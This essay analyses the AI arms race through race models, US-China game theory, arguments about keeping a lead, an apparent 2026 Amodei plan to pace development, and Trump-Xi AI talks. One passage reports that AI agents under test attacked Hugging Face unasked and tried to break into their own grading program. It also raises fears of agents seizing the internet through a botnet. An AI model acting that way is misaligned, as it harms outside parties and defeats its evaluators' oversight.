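*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (every possible precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its level of precaution, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of being safe and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone, including the winner.

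The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with no enmity is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, while one with full enmity considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so it will accept almost any risk to win.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by 0.2. With full enmity, the leader takes precautions of only 0.2, because if it took more, a rival taking almost none could overtake it. The chance of disaster is then 80%. In this two-team case, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would double the precautions, but so would halving the enmity, because a less hostile rival would rather let a careful leader win than win recklessly itself. People who want a bigger lead and people who want better relations can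 therefore both cite this model.

The average chance of disaster depends on the number of teams, how hostile they are to each other and what they know. These figures are based on the assumption that each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | What the teams know | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Full | Nobody's skill, not even their own | 50% |
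| 2 | Full | Everybody's skill | 67% |
| 2 | Half | Everybody's skill | 42% |
| 3 | Full | Everybody's skill | 75% |

Adding a third team makes disaster more likely because it usually narrows the gap between the best two. Knowing where rivals stand, whether from a public leaderboard or a good spy, could also make a race more dangerous, which *Racing to the precipice* calls surprising. Teams that know they are level can be sure that dropping one precaution would win them the race, which they could not tell without that information.

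The percentages are high because, in the model, an AI built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and a team can make up for a great lack of skill by being reckless. If skill mattered twice as much, the 67% in the second row would fall to 42%. The model also leaves out any government that could punish a reckless team. It is more useful for showing what makes a race worse than for estimating how dangerous the present one is.

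Adding developers is risky even if they all mean well. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release it.

### When is racing the best reply?

A two-player game between the United States and China shows why governments might race even if both would prefer not to. Each player can race or pace. Pacing means developing AI only as fast as it can be made safe. The first number in each cell is how well the United States does, and the second is how well China does.

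| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States paces** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **The United States races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China paces, the United States does better by racing (a payoff of 5 instead of 4). If China races, the United States still does better by racing (2 instead of 1). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 4 by pacing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a government certain that its rival would pace would still gain by racing.

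RAND researchers used a prisoner's dilemma to study the race to AGI. They concluded that countries will have reasons to speed up until they can coordinate based on "common knowledge" of the global risks. This requires each government to understand the danger, know that the other understands it, and know that the other knows this.

The game changes if racing alone is dangerous enough for the racer. Suppose that a lone racer has a 40% chance of losing control of its AI and ending up with nothing. The racer's expected payoff falls from 5 to 3 (60% of 5), while the other payoffs stay the same. Pacing is now the best reply to pacing, because it yields 4 rather than 3, but racing is still the best reply to racing. Mutual pacing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one the players reach depends on whether they trust each other to pace.

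Pacing takes quite a lot of trust. If the United States thinks there is a 60% chance that China will pace, its expected payoff is 2.8 from pacing and 2.6 from racing. At 40%, its expected payoff is 2.2 from pacing and 2.4 from racing. With these payoffs, the United States should pace only if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same.

Much of the disagreement about racing is over which of these games the two countries are playing. The first game becomes the second once the lone racer's chance of disaster exceeds 20%, because the racer's expected payoff is then less than 4. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore give opposite advice if one puts that chance at 5% and the other at 40%. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk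 or that it poses none.

### How talk of a race can start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as a race. They warned that these risks could include cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also accepted that this language reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small number of researchers and China announcing that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

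What each government believes about the other makes no difference in the first game, since both will race anyway, but it can decide the outcome of the second. Suppose American officials think there is a 60% chance that China will pace, but hear so often that China is racing that their estimate falls to 40%. They now have good reason to race. Chinese officials see this and race too, which seems to confirm the warnings. CNAS (2019) went further than Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, arguing that the perception of a race was the real danger because it would lead countries to rush out unsafe systems. The Chinese conference participant who complained in 2025 that America's Action Plan had made it harder to argue for guardrails was describing the start of such a process.

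Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers and others to describe AI in ways that encourage cooperation. How much this would help depends on what China's government wants. It would help if both countries preferred to pace but distrusted each other. If China had already decided to race, and American officials adopted friendlier language and slowed down, the United States would get 1, the worst result in the table.

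### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to superintelligence could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI it builds. The risk of losing the race is not by itself a good reason to slow down, since a country afraid of losing could also try harder. It is a better reason not to start a contest that only one country can win.

A race could make war more likely in several ways. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, which may tempt governments to let AI decide when to launch nuclear missiles. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in charge, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system set a precedent for automating launch decisions. Secret hacking could also lead both sides to expect victory, because a country might not know that its enemy had broken into its defences. A government that expected its rival to gain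 a decisive advantage might attack first.

Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that last possibility. Many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. They think this could change if a country saw that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to stop what it saw as a dangerous change in the balance of power.

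The third danger is losing control of advanced AI, which would harm the winner of the race too. Racing leaves less time to work out how to control such systems, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to do safety research together. Rendall and colleagues quote *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper that compares such a race to "global Russian roulette". The paper warns that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if they thought the alternative was falling behind. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote it, have both urged America to win the AI contest, so fear of an unrestrained race is not limited to people who object to American leadership.

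If no country wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing this. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop people from using nuclear weapons without authorisation. AI safety methods may be harder to share because, unlike these devices, a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better product or weapon.

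### What a lead could buy

Leopold Aschenbrenner used the danger of losing control of AI as an argument for racing. In his 2024 essay he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could "cash in" part of it to spend longer on safety, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Anthropic's safety argument for a longer American lead relies on the same idea.

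The game shows how this could work. Suppose the United States is so far ahead that it would not fall behind by pacing while China races. Its payoff for doing so might rise from 1 to 2.5. Pacing would then be its best choice whatever China did (4 against 3 if China paces, and 2.5 against 2 if China races), so it would not need to trust China.

China might then have less reason to cooperate. If pacing together meant staying in second place permanently, it might be worth only 2.5 to China instead of 4, while racing alone would still be worth 3. China would race, and the United States could pace only until its lead ran out. A large lead makes restraint safer for the leader but less attractive to the follower, unless the leader offers something in return, such as access to chips or a share of the benefits.

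The lead that matters for safety is also the lead over the nearest competitor. In the model, a team ten months ahead of a Chinese rival but one month ahead of an American one has only one month for extra precautions. A national lead therefore adds little safety unless American companies can agree to slow down together, or Congress can make them.

Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power in the United States. The plan also works only if the government that wins the lead wants to use it to improve safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so.

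The United States would also have to race to gain a comfortable lead, taking the risks of racing before it had the safety the lead was supposed to provide. The argument that seeking a lead makes AI safer is strongest for a country that is already well ahead.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, asked the leading country and its companies to give up some of their lead. He had two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face without being asked to, and had also tried to break into the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network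 of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps, which countries and companies need not take in strict order:

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators the same kind of continuing access as its employees, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Amodei compared them to the supervisors some governments place inside banks.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need help from their governments, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
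3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that they comply.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. In the game, evaluators help by giving each player better grounds for trusting the others. But when only one company opens itself to inspection, its rivals learn what it is doing and it learns nothing about them, so the full benefit comes only when others do the same.

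Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compared learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinating the pace of development would not make the United States lose its lead.

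This last claim is doubtful if only Americans slow down. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and its developers work at half speed for a year, while Chinese developers keep their pace. The Americans make six months' worth of progress and the Chinese make twelve, so the lead shrinks to one month. Most evaluators put the American lead in 2026 at three to eight months, so a delay of one or two years would erase it.

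Amodei could reply that Chinese developers learn from American models, so a slower leader may also slow its followers. He could add that tighter export controls could give American developers the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028. That lead would be long enough for the delay he wants, but he feared the arrival of a dangerous group of agents by September 2027 at the latest. If he is right about both dates, the lead will come too late to allow the delay, and American developers will need China to slow down too.

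The support for a joint slowdown from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind matters because a company that is trying to win usually has little reason to ask for one. It fits the second game, in which developers may be willing to slow down if they expect the others to do the same. But a company loses nothing by supporting a general slowdown that it does not expect to happen. Trump dismissed the companies' concerns, and the accord he signed with six of them later that month did not limit how fast they could develop AI.

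In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei wanted companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators. He also wanted speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by then. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wanted to keep export controls.

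Amodei also admitted a "real tension" in Anthropic's strategy. The company hopes to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. For example, Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He thinks this works better when Anthropic is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A government that wants to lead in order to set a good example has the same problem. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Anthropic has done more to spread good practices or to speed up its competitors, and Amodei is not neutral.

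### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Their talks on AI are a partial test of whether a lead brings bargaining power. At the first meeting, in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think there would be talks if China were leading. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that he expected to put "U.S. values" into the resulting practices and then "roll those out to the world". The more modest immediate aim was to develop best practices that would keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models.

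In September Bessent proposed a channel for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Less than a week later the two governments agreed to set up the channel. They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from growing.

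Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Within days of the summit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, saying America's large lead left him no reason to do anything. This is a serious problem for the argument that a lead brings bargaining power. Bessent may have been right that the lead brought China into talks, but it also made Trump less interested in what he could get from them.

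Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

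In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, alongside energy and farm products, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report by China's state news agency. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told the gathering of Pacific leaders he opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

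Bessent reported the most important result the next day, saying that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he insisted that this had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Chinese agency's report of the meeting mentioned human control of AI but not a military agreement. If Bessent described it correctly, the promise covers more than the one President Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also harder to check, because an army could switch a drone from human to automatic control with a software update.

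The new American rule on chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Rivalry and cooperation evidently continued side by side, which counts against the view that a close contest rules out cooperation. But an incident channel, an exchange of testing methods and a promise about weapons leave both countries free to train new models as fast as they can, so these measures reduce some dangers of a race without showing whether either country would slow down.

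China may also have been content with slow talks. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes a Taiwanese scholar who thought Xi's aim was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". A former Chinese official said that Beijing had learned to keep its promises step by step. Moving slowly makes sense for a country that expects to catch up, and it weakens the case for using a lead as leverage, because the leader's position gets worse while the talks go on.

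Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could make the incident channel more useful by agreeing in advance what each side has to report. Otherwise, an American official who learned that a company had lost control of its agents would have to choose, perhaps within hours, between warning Beijing and hiding a weakness in America's best AI from its main rival.
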